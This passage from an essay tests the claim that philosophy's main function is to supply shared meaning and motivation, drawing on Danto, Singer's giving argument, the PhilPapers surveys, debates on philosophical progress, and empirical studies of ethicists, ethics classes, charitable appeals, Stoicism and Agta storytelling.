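If he is right, this case fits Leventov's account better than the philosophy of physics does. A shared theory partly makes the boxes art, so the people who hold it aren't just describing something that was already there. In a community with no theory of art, the boxes would only be cartons, whereas electrons behave the same way whatever physicists believe about them.

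The example also shows that such a theory needn't be widely shared. In 1965 Canadian customs officials wanted to charge duty on some of Warhol's boxes as ordinary merchandise, and the director of the National Gallery of Canada agreed that they weren't sculpture. Warhol's dealer and the customs officials could see the same boxes but lacked a common theory, and whether duty was owed depended on which theory was applied.

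Danto's influence was more limited than his argument might suggest. Warhol had exhibited his Brillo boxes before Danto wrote about them, so the essay explained a change that artists and dealers had already started. It mainly gave critics a concept and a word, "artworld", which people now use for the community of artists, critics and galleries.

Danto thought the people who painted the caves at Lascaux wouldn't have known they were making art, since they had no theory of it. Many people find this hard to believe, because people can surely make and admire beautiful pictures without having a theory of art. Danto could reply that they would be admiring the pictures without classifying them as art. His claim that knowing something is art requires a theory is more convincing for works like Warhol's, which look just like ordinary objects, than for art in general. Either way, he was making a claim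 about how people see things that could be true or false, not offering an inspiring story.

### Giving: an argument and a promise

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while millions of refugees from what is now Bangladesh were short of food and shelter. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
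3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, at the cost of things that matter much less.
4. So they ought to give.

To support step 2, Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You ought to pull the child out, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer saw no moral reason to care less about a child who is far away, or to do less because other people could help too. He concluded that giving is a duty rather than optional generosity.

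The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Economists and doctors can check step 3 by studying what aid achieves. Step 2 is harder to check, and it seems to require people to keep giving until another donation would hurt them about as much as it would help someone else. Singer accepted this, but he also offered a weaker version, on which people need to give up only what has no moral significance. Other philosophers reject step 2 as too demanding, because they think there is a limit to what anyone can be morally required to do.

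In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, helped found Giving What We Can. He has named Singer's writing and Thomas Pogge's work on global poverty as inspirations. The organisation asks people to pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and thousands have done so. Singer has since founded his own organisation, The Life You Can Save, which also encourages people to pledge.

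The pledge's 10% figure doesn't follow from the argument. A well-paid lawyer could give far more than a tenth of her salary before losing anything as important as a child's life. But a tenth is easy to remember, has a long history in religious giving, and is the same for everyone, which makes it a good norm for a group. The argument gives people a reason to give, and the pledge adds a specific promise and the company of others who have made it. Alcibiades agreed with Socrates but slipped back when he was away from him, and pledges seem designed for people with the same weakness. So the shared-meaning account fits the pledge better than it fits the essay, which each reader considers separately.

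The number of pledges doesn't show how many people the argument persuaded. Some who signed already gave a tenth of their income and joined others who did the same. Others wanted to help and learned from the argument how much to give, or where. Only some would otherwise have given little or nothing.

For example, suppose that 100 people earn $40,000 each and pledge 10%, which comes to $400,000 a year. If 60 of them already gave 10%, 30 gave 4% and 10 gave nothing, the increase is

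30 × $2,400 + 10 × $4,000 = $112,000.

This is 28% of the total, and some of the increase may be due to friends who had signed rather than to the argument. These numbers are invented, but real pledge counts have the same problem. Experimenters can reduce it by randomly choosing who reads an argument and then comparing donations.

Counting pledges also leaves out readers who did nothing. Singer's essay is a standard text in ethics courses, and most students who read it don't pledge a tenth of their income. Some probably think the argument fails. Others may find it convincing and still do nothing, which would count against the idea that convincing moral arguments reliably motivate people.

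### What four chosen cases can establish

Philosophy's contribution to each case depends partly on what people would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The last column of the table therefore contains reasonable guesses.

| Case | Clearest contribution | Without the philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Helped to produce a true answer | Probably a long delay, as few physicists cared about the question |
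| Medicine | A shared vocabulary | New rules anyway, since Congress had already demanded them |
| Art | A concept that explained a change | The same boxes in the same gallery |
| Giving | A motive for some people | Less giving, but nobody knows how much less |

The guess about physics has some support. Shimony described Bell's theorem as elegant but not very difficult, and physicists could have found it at any time after 1935. Nobody did for almost thirty years, and hardly anyone reacted for several years after Bell published it.

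The cases support the claim that philosophy supplies shared meaning and motivation, with giving as the best example. Bell's theorem is a strong counterexample to the claim that philosophy supplies only these. The cases do little to settle whether shared meaning is philosophy's most important function, because that depends on how often each kind of contribution occurs and how much it matters, and four cases can't establish either.

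These four cases are also unusual because they had an effect outside philosophy. Philosophers of physics, medicine and art have published a huge number of articles that no physicist, doctor or artist ever used, and nobody would pick one of those as an illustration. A supporter of Leventov could choose four religious or political movements, an opponent could choose four questions that became sciences, and both accounts would be true.

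Leventov's claim was about *most* applied philosophy, so it needs a different kind of test. Researchers could draw a few hundred articles at random from journals in these fields and trace who used each one, and for what. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as a true answer, a usable concept, a shared vocabulary or a motive. Otherwise they could fit almost any success to whichever account they already preferred, since a vocabulary that helps a committee agree is also, in a way, shared meaning.

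## Surveys of philosophers on aims and agreement

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers 100 philosophical questions, including what philosophy aims at and whether it makes progress. They published the results in 2023 as *Philosophers on Philosophy*. The survey repeated all 30 questions from a smaller one they ran in 2009, so the results also show how opinion had changed since then.

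The survey went to 7,685 people. Most had permanent or tenure-track posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US, and the rest worked in other countries but had published in English. In all, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone got 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from the other 60, and could answer more. They could accept or lean towards an answer, and could endorse several, so the percentages for some questions add up to more than 100.

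About four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and more than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the results for gender and specialism, and few figures changed by more than three points. But they had no data on other reasons for not replying, such as a dislike of multiple-choice questions about philosophy.

### What philosophers think they are aiming at

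One of the main questions was which aim of philosophy is most important:

| Aim | Chose it, alone or with others | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| Truth or knowledge | 42.2% | 17.7% |
| Wisdom | 31.2% | 10.1% |
| Goodness or justice | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Happiness | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Other | 10.8% | |

The survey didn't offer shared meaning and motivation as an option. Of the options it did offer, understanding is the closest to having a coherent story, and wisdom, goodness and happiness are closer to having a reason to act, but people can pursue all of these alone. Leventov and Sellars could both have chosen understanding, even though Sellars thought it required knowing many truths, so the 55.8% who chose it don't favour either of them. Respondents could write in their own answer, but people rarely write in an answer nobody has suggested. Bourget and Chalmers,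 in *Editors' thoughts*, call their grouping of the aims "somewhat arbitrary" and accept that the survey's options often left out possible answers.

Even with a better list of options, a survey of philosophers wouldn't have told us much about philosophy's function. Philosophers may describe their aims correctly and still leave out what philosophy does for its readers, whom nobody surveyed. Similarly, professional footballers would probably say that the aim of a match is to win, which is true but leaves out what a club does for the thousands of people who sing together in the stands. Philosophers may also misjudge their motives, since few people would admit to showing off, which is on Leventov's list of reasons for doing philosophy. And people who mainly want to give others a common purpose may become priests or political organisers instead of philosophers, so the survey would miss them.

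Respondents judged each method separately. Conceptual analysis, or working out what our concepts involve, was the most popular, with 71% counting it among the most useful or important. It was followed by philosophy that draws on empirical results (60%), formal methods such as logic (56%), intuitions (50%), the study of language (46%) and conceptual engineering (40%). Only 33% chose experimental philosophy, which tests people's judgements about philosophical cases, and 36% rejected it. Bourget and Chalmers left out many other methods, including reflective equilibrium.

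Of the philosophers surveyed, 42% thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little and 4% none. More of them, 56%, thought there was a lot of philosophical knowledge, while 33% thought there was a little and 4% none. Philosophers have reason to think well of a subject they have spent their careers on, so the answers of the 47% who saw only a little progress are perhaps more informative than those of the 42% who saw a lot.

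### How much philosophers agree

The table shows four central questions. Compatibilists think people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians about free will think that it exists and that it requires some choices to be undetermined. Physicalists think the mind is physical. Platonists think numbers and other abstract objects exist, and nominalists deny this.

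| Question | All respondents, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% | Compatibilism 59.1% | Compatibilism 62.8% |
| God | Atheism 67%, theism 19% | Atheism 72.8% | Atheism 74.2% |
| Mind | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% | Physicalism 56.5% | Physicalism 57.4% |
| Abstract objects | Nominalism 42%, Platonism 38% | Nominalism 37.7%, Platonism 39.3% | Nominalism 36.7%, Platonism 37.2% |

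The last two columns compare similar groups of about 100 departments, with 931 respondents in 2009 and 648 in 2020. A change of one or two points could easily come from who happened to reply. Support for classical logic fell much further, from 51.6% to 39.8%, but support for its rivals rose by less than two points. Most of the difference went to "other", which in this comparison includes anyone who endorsed several answers. The 2020 survey made that easier, so its design may explain part of the fall.

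Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took both surveys. On most questions, the balance of opinion in this group moved by less than two points. They take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although switches in opposite directions cancel out in this comparison.

The order of the questions affected some answers. In the trolley case, 63% of respondents would divert the trolley, and in the footbridge case, 56% wouldn't push the man. Among those who wouldn't push him, 84% of people who saw the trolley case first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge case first. This fits the idea that people build a coherent view one element at a time, so that whatever they consider first influences the rest. But the effect seems unusual, because Bourget and Chalmers chose nine other pairs of related questions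 to test and found no clear effect of order in any of them.

### Chalmers on convergence

Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), used the first survey to argue that philosophers have made less progress than scientists. He accepts that philosophy makes some progress and that there are several kinds. The kind he measures is collective convergence to the truth, which means that more and more of a community come to accept the correct answer. His argument is:

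1. Philosophers have converged much less on the big questions of their field than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs.
2. If so, philosophers have also converged less on the *true* answers to those questions.
3. So there has been less convergence to the truth in philosophy.

Step 2 could fail if scientists had mostly converged on errors, which Chalmers thinks is unlikely. People call a question big today partly because they disagree about it, so for step 1 he compares questions that were big at the start of a period.

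Chalmers's best example compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Hilbert wanted to give mathematicians something to solve, whereas Russell was introducing beginners to questions that were already centuries old. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

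To put a number on agreement, Chalmers suggests comparing how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. Here is a simple version for a question with two answers. Suppose that a share p of those who choose a side choose the first answer. Two of them picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two people tossing coins disagree half the time. So

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p) / 0.5 = (2p − 1)²,

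which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. In the comparable departments, agreement about whether the mind is physical rose from 0.12 to 0.14 between the surveys, and agreement about God rose from 0.44 to 0.51. Agreement about abstract objects stayed at almost exactly 0.

Chalmers thinks philosophers converge so little because their arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. For example, anyone who finds the conclusion of Singer's argument for giving too demanding can reject step 2. A mathematician who denied an axiom to avoid an unwelcome theorem would be much less likely to be taken seriously. Philosophers often respond to a good objection by refining their view, so the disagreement becomes more sophisticated but doesn't end.

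He finds more convergence on smaller claims, especially negative ones, such as the claim that knowledge isn't justified true belief. The newer survey casts doubt even on this example, since 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may use "justified" so strictly that the man with the stopped clock doesn't count as justified. Others may think that he does know the time.

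Philosophers could agree strongly and still be wrong. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A large majority is therefore good evidence only if we already have reason to think its members are better than chance at this kind of question. Philosophers' judgements, like their texts, are also far from independent.

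### Stoljar on old problems and new ones

Stoljar (2017), in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is more optimistic because he thinks philosophers have solved many old problems and moved on to others. One of his examples is René Descartes's argument in the seventeenth century that the mind isn't physical:

1. Matter is just extension, or taking up space in the way that geometry describes.
2. We understand both thought and extension clearly enough to see that thought can't consist of extension.
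3. So thought isn't material.

Scientists and philosophers later rejected step 1. They came to think of matter as something that *fills* space, and left open what that something was. So nobody could claim to understand matter as clearly as Descartes's argument requires. Stoljar concludes that this mind-body problem is solved, even if Descartes was right that thought isn't a kind of extension.

Stoljar distinguishes a topic, such as how mind and matter are related, from the particular questions people ask about it. Philosophers have returned to the same topics for centuries, but he thinks they often ask new questions. They still argue about whether the mind is physical, for example, but he regards this as a successor problem, a new question that follows an earlier one. Similarly, a historian who discovers what caused the Second World War can then ask what caused that cause without undoing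 the discovery.

Eric Dietrich, who thinks philosophy makes no progress, imagines Aristotle attending lectures at a modern university. The physics would baffle him, but he would soon join in the discussions of ethics and metaphysics. Stoljar's distinction is a good reply to part of this, because Aristotle might recognise the topics without knowing the current questions. But it doesn't explain why he would be so much more lost in physics, since he had written about some of the topics there too.

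Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century. The disagreement depends on which question people wanted answered. They know whether Descartes's argument works, but they don't know whether a purely physical thing can think, which they could have asked without assuming anything about extension.

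Chalmers and Stoljar could therefore both be right about the history. Almost everyone now rejects Descartes's account of matter, but 52% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favour physicalism and 32% reject it. Stoljar has shown that philosophers can rule out an influential argument. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than finding out what the mind is, and I suspect most people who ask about progress in philosophy mean the larger question.

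### Does disagreement favour the shared-meaning account?

If there is a correct answer about abstract objects, then either the 42% of surveyed philosophers who are nominalists or the 38% who are Platonists are wrong. So training in philosophy isn't enough to get such questions right. One explanation is that the questions have no correct answers, and that philosophers are choosing between stories. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view about ethics, but doesn't find it plausible for philosophy as a whole. He also considers whether philosophers may talk past one another, whether their questions may be far from any clear data, and whether human minds may be badly suited to them. We would expect roughly this much disagreement if the questions had true answers that were very hard to find.

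This disagreement is also awkward for the shared-meaning account, because people who disagree this much don't share a story. Asked about the meaning of life, 33% of respondents thought it was subjective, 32% thought it was objective and 16% thought there was none. If philosophers shared stories within a few large camps, someone's view on one question should help predict their views on the others, but it helps only a little. Whether a philosopher believes in God accounts for 3.5% of the variation in the other answers, and the ten most predictive answers together account for about 12%. Some views do go together, such as theism and libertarianism about free will. But many of the questions concern technical matters, such as how proper names work, that wouldn't be part of anyone's story about how to live.

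Disagreement might also weaken the motivation a story provides. *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (Coliva and Doulas 2024) discusses the problem that people may have to suspend a belief when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees. A philosopher who did this for every disputed question in the survey would have few convictions left to act on. Chalmers thinks a good argument can sometimes give a person knowledge even when their peers reject it, so disagreement doesn't always require giving up the belief.

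A supporter of Leventov could reply that philosophers, like novelists, supply stories for other people and needn't agree among themselves. But the stories have to reach those people. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes philosophers who spend years trying to publish on narrow questions for very few readers, while the profession's growing output brings no convergence on the big ones. *Making Philosophical Progress* blames a narrow idea of philosophy's core questions both for doubts about progress and for the failure to reach the general public, and recommends valuing new tools for thinking and a wider range of topics. If academic philosophers rarely reach the public, most shared meaning must come from elsewhere, perhaps from religions, political movements and a few popular authors.

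The clearest sign of a shared outlook in the survey comes from philosophers of religion. Of those who chose a side, 78% believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists may have found better arguments, as a truth-directed account would suggest, or they may have chosen the specialism because they already believed. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include what respondents believed before they specialized.

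## Studies of what philosophy does to people

If philosophy's main role is to motivate, people who study it should act differently from people who don't. Researchers have looked for such differences among ethics professors, university students, schoolchildren and people who read short texts online. The professors have studied by far the most philosophy, but they chose to, so any difference might predate their studies. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who reads what, but their readers usually get only minutes of philosophy.

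### Ethics professors

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports 18 measures of how professional ethicists behave compared with other professors. Several come from a survey the two ran in early 2009, which they describe more fully in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They wrote to 980 professors in five US states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers with other specialisms and 167 professors from other departments. The professors first rated how good or bad various actions were, then answered questions about their own conduct.

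| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat mammals | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Think not being an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Are organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat. The difference in whether they ate meat at dinner was much smaller and could be due to chance. On organ donation, the groups differed in opinion but hardly at all in what they did.

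People misreport their own virtue, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also tested some conduct directly. They sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, with questions about things like office hours. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59% and other professors 58%, a difference that could easily be chance even with more than 3,000 emails. The emails also showed how little the professors' own reports were worth. Of 122 people who said they replied to every student and who received all three messages, only 31% answered all three. (Some professors later explained that by "student" they had understood a student whose name they recognised.)

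On charity, the evidence from self-reports conflicts with the evidence from behavior. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 66% of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income the year before, compared with 42% of other philosophers. But the researchers had also promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. The promise made no difference among ethicists, 59% of whom replied with or without it. Among other philosophers, the group that claimed to give least, it raised the response rate from 59% to 67%.

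Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 of the measures, counting how often people fell short of a norm such as voting or taking their rubbish away after a conference talk. Ethicists fell short in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ethicists doing 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse. The pooled figure weights conference manners and emails heavily because those studies had the most observations, but the two groups also had about the same rate when every measure counted equally.

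One explanation, which Schwitzgebel and Rust call "motivationally ineffectual discovery", is that ethicists learn moral truths but don't change their behavior. Another is that reflection changes neither opinions nor conduct. This doesn't easily explain the large difference in opinions about meat, unless people who already disapproved of eating it were more likely to become ethicists. A third is that reflective people adjust their principles to excuse what they already do. If so, ethicists' opinions should match their conduct unusually well, but overall they don't. The correlation between opinions and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

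The comparison can't show how any of these professors would have behaved if they hadn't studied ethics. Perhaps some of them took up the subject because they found it hard to behave well, and studying it brought them up to average. The other philosophers have also studied a good deal of ethics, which would hide an effect that philosophy has on everyone who studies it. As of 2014, all the published studies came from the same research group.

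Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner have since repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their main conclusion that ethicists held stricter views but did not behave better or more consistently. The one exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely than their colleagues to be vegetarian. There is a hint of this in the American survey, where 27% of the ethicists said they never ate mammals, although ethicists as a group had eaten them about as often as others the night before. Moral argument may therefore change whether some people eat meat.

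These results are evidence against the idea that thinking hard about ethics makes people good. They are weaker evidence against Leventov's account, because it is about stories that people share, and ethics professors spend much of their time criticising one another's stories. A study of a school like Epicurus's, whose members ate together and corrected one another's faults, would be a better test, but nobody has compared such a group with its neighbours in this way.

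### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested directly whether philosophy affects meat-eating. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a group with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

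People may say this to please a teacher, so the more important evidence is what the students bought. Schwitzgebel and colleagues obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure was still 52% among students who had studied charity, but 45% among those who had studied meat. The effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

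(52 − 45) − (52 − 52) = 7 percentage points,

or roughly one in every seven or eight of the purchases with meat. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that the students went back to eating more meat during the two months of data.

The receipts cover only 37% of the students and exclude food eaten at home or off campus. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real, but was surprised that a single day in class could produce it and couldn't rule out another cause. She added that if a nudge did change the students' behavior, a later one might reverse it.

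It is also unclear which part of the class worked. Schwitzgebel guessed that social influence mattered most, since students may have met vegetarian classmates or teaching assistants and concluded that vegetarianism was normal or manageable. He ranked the video second and the argument last. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a larger part.

The three of them tested the video in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time all 730 students, in three classes, read and discussed an argument by the philosopher James Rachels, which goes roughly as follows:

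1. It is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason.
2. Factory farming causes animals a great deal of pain.
3. Enjoying the taste of meat isn't a good enough reason for this.
4. So people should stop eating factory-farmed meat.

Half of the students also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after, and students also bought less meat. The researchers found no clear difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't, so the footage probably didn't cause most of the effect in the first study.

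The second study is weaker in other ways. Every student studied meat, so there was no comparison group to show whether meat purchases would have fallen that term anyway, and the researchers had receipts for only 113 students. They also couldn't separate the effect of Rachels's argument from that of the discussion, because every student had both. The difference matters for the shared-meaning account. If the argument persuaded students one by one, philosophy motivated them without their needing to share anything. If they changed because their classmates were changing, the class worked more like a very small school of philosophy, and a discussion without an argument might have worked too.

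Meat was also a favourable topic, because ethicists differed most from other professors in their opinions about it and because people can change what they buy for lunch the same day. A class on honesty or on duties to one's parents might have much less effect.

### Arguments and stories about giving

Singer's essay on famine relief gives people an argument for donating, while charities usually show them a picture of a child. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with preregistered hypotheses that compared the two approaches. The argument used Singer's drowning child and added that people's greater concern for nearby victims evolved and is therefore a poor guide to whom they should help. The emotional appeal was a picture of a single child in need, which had worked well in earlier research.

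Both appeals increased donations, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The two may still not be equally effective, since an experiment can miss a modest difference. The researchers had predicted that people who got both appeals would give more than those who got only one, but the results didn't support this.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four other experiments, run online, in which a story about a child whose life improved because of donations increased giving more reliably than philosophical arguments did. Some participants read both the story and an argument, and others read a neutral text, such as a passage from a school physics book. Schwitzgebel also reported the result in a blog post, *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022).

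The participants had little at stake. In the first experiment the money was hypothetical. In the others, they had a 10% chance of winning $10 and decided how much of it they would give away, so a promise of $1 cost them 10 cents on average. Singer wanted his readers to give far more, and to keep giving.

Perhaps the arguments were just bad. Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind (2024), describes a contest in which he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman invited people to write better ones. They received 90 entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists, and tested 20. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Singer write that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection, and then ask readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight.

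*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Kirstan Brodie, Schwitzgebel and others, reports a later experiment in which 2,161 participants read either a neutral text or one of five arguments chosen from 90 as especially promising. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more. Some philosophical arguments can therefore increase small donations, but because these five were selected for their promise, we can't infer much from them about the average argument in an ethics journal. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, by an independent team, still calls the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive.

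The successful arguments are also hard to separate from stories. Readers are asked to picture their own child going blind in the winning entry, and a child drowning in front of them in Singer's argument. A reader who gives may have followed the reasoning or been upset by the picture. Experimenters could test this by keeping the child in the story but making the argument invalid. If readers gave just as much, the logic would seem to have contributed little.

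The experiments fit reasonably well with the idea that people turn to narrative for a reason to act. They give less support to the idea that philosophy supplies the narrative, because the story that worked in 2022 was an ordinary account of a child whom donors had helped, and writing it didn't require a philosopher.

### Does philosophy improve thinking?

Philosophy departments often promise to teach students to think. If they succeed, philosophy has an important function besides motivation, which fits Dai's view that philosophy helps people reason about new kinds of problems.

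Philosophy graduates do very well on reasoning tests, but that may be because good reasoners tend to like philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez reviewed the evidence in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024) and concluded that it was too weak to settle the matter. They had much better data for *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), which used the records of more than half a million students at hundreds of American universities and colleges, including measures of what the students were like when they arrived.

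They found that students with stronger abilities at the start were indeed more likely to choose philosophy. They then adjusted for this. To see how the adjustment works, suppose that philosophy graduates score 8 points more than other graduates on a final test. Suppose also that they were 10 points ahead when they arrived, and that each point of advantage on arrival usually leads to 0.6 points at the end, whatever a student studies. Their head start then accounts for 6 of the 8 points, which leaves

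8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2

points that philosophy might have added. These numbers are invented. With the real data, Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophy graduates still did better than those in every other subject on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and on a measure of intellectual dispositions such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

This is the best evidence so far that studying philosophy improves people's thinking, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Researchers can adjust only for what someone measured. If two students arrive with the same scores, the one who loves arguing may both choose philosophy and improve faster, whatever subject they study. The reasoning tests are also admissions tests for law school or graduate school, and the philosophy students who take them may not be typical.

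People could use better reasoning for truth and justice or for personal gain. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) point out in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a summary for general readers, that their measures don't show how graduates use their abilities.

Researchers in England could run proper experiments because they could assign whole schools. In Philosophy for Children, pupils discuss ideas such as truth, fairness or bullying every week. The first trial covered 3,159 primary pupils in 48 schools. A Durham University team evaluated it and estimated that the lessons put pupils about two months ahead in reading and maths, with a larger benefit for disadvantaged children. Camden reports in *EEF defends philosophy report* that critics attacked the trial's methods and that the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that paid for the trial, defended them.

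The charity then paid for a larger trial in 198 schools. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that the lessons improved pupils' reading or maths. The second trial had about four times as many schools and different evaluators, so it is more reasonable to conclude that the first result was a fluke or a product of its methods than to average the two results.

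Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021) questions whether these were the right things to measure. The programme is supposed to make children more thoughtful and reasonable, and a child could become much better at listening to an opponent without reading any faster. This is a fair objection to the second trial, but supporters who make it can't rely on the first trial as evidence either, because it measured the same subjects.

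The American and English results don't contradict each other, because a university degree involves far more philosophy than a weekly lesson and the researchers tested different abilities. The English trials are better evidence about cause and effect, but the American study is better evidence about the kind of thinking philosophers say they teach.

### Does it make life feel more meaningful?

Psychologists usually measure meaning in life with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements like "My life has a clear purpose." Hardly anyone has used these questionnaires in a controlled study of philosophy.

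The closest match is Stoic Week, an annual event in which volunteers follow Stoic advice for seven days. In 2023 its organiser, Modern Stoicism, asked participants about their sense of meaning before and after the week. An increase in their scores would be weak evidence that the exercises caused it, because participants had chosen to try Stoicism, there was no control group, and those who disliked the exercises had little reason to fill in the second questionnaire.

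Better-designed studies have measured other outcomes, such as distress. *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy* reports a randomised trial in which dialysis patients who had lessons in Stoic principles were less distressed a month later than those who hadn't. Their confidence in their own abilities didn't clearly improve. The patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Researchers at Birkbeck, University of London, found that online exercises based on Stoicism made people at risk of anxiety and depression less emotionally vulnerable. In *Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?*, Brown, MacLellan and colleagues (2022) looked at those two outcomes in 24 medical students who had twelve days of training.

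Philosophical counselling, which helps clients examine the reasoning behind their problems, has less evidence to support it. Cohen, Piozzini and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 20 carers to an hour of this counselling or to a mindfulness exercise and studied their anxiety and depression.

The Stoics promised peace of mind, so these are sensible outcomes for testing Stoicism. But people can be calm without finding life meaningful, and parents of a newborn may find life full of meaning while having no calm at all.

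The best controlled evidence about meaning comes from psychotherapy. *Existential Therapies*, an analysis of 15 randomised trials with 1,792 participants, includes six studies of therapies that try to help people find meaning. Immediately after treatment, treated people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on meaning in life than untreated people, and 0.57 higher at a later follow-up. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.65 puts the average treated person above about 74% of untreated people.

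That is a large effect for psychotherapy. Many of these therapies borrow from philosophers, so it is at least plausible that philosophical ideas can increase people's sense of meaning. But a therapist also listens to and encourages the client week after week. A client may get a sense of purpose from these meetings without taking much from the philosophy, and six studies can't separate the effects of the two.

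### Stories and cooperation among the Agta

All the studies so far measured individuals. The best-known study of what stories do for a group is about hunter-gatherer storytelling, not philosophy. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2017) studied the Agta of the Philippines. Many Agta stories recommend cooperation and equality. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, turn out to be equally strong, and agree to take turns.

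Smith and colleagues asked people in different Agta camps who the good storytellers were, and had them play a game in which each player decided how much rice to keep and how much to give to others in the camp. People gave more away in camps with a larger share of good storytellers. The Agta also preferred to live with good storytellers, who had more surviving children than other people. The researchers conclude that one function of storytelling may be to organise cooperation.

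In ProSocial World (2017), one of the researchers suggests how this could work. A hunter who shares his catch today needs to know that others will share theirs tomorrow, so people must expect each other to share as well as believe in sharing themselves. When the whole camp hears the same story about the sun and the moon, everyone learns the rule and knows that the others have heard it too.

This is the most precise version anyone has offered of the "shared" part of Leventov's claim. It doesn't require the story to be true, or Agta listeners to believe that the sun once fought the moon. It also suggests that a philosophy book would do less for cooperation if a thousand people read it alone than if they read it together, since the solitary readers wouldn't know about one another.

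The evidence that storytelling causes cooperation is a correlation, however. People in generous camps may have more time and goodwill for storytelling. Or good storytellers, whom the Agta prefer as neighbours, may have a choice of camp and pick the generous ones. Even if stories do cause cooperation, the study doesn't show what arguments or theories add to them.

### Which parts of the claim researchers have tested

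Researchers have tested several times whether philosophy *motivates* people. A single philosophy class changed what some students ate, and carefully selected arguments increased small donations. But a career in ethics seems to make little difference to most conduct. Philosophy seems able to motivate people on particular questions, usually modestly, and stories often do so at least as well.

They have barely tested *meaning*. The controlled studies of Stoicism mostly measured distress, and the controlled studies of meaning tested therapy.

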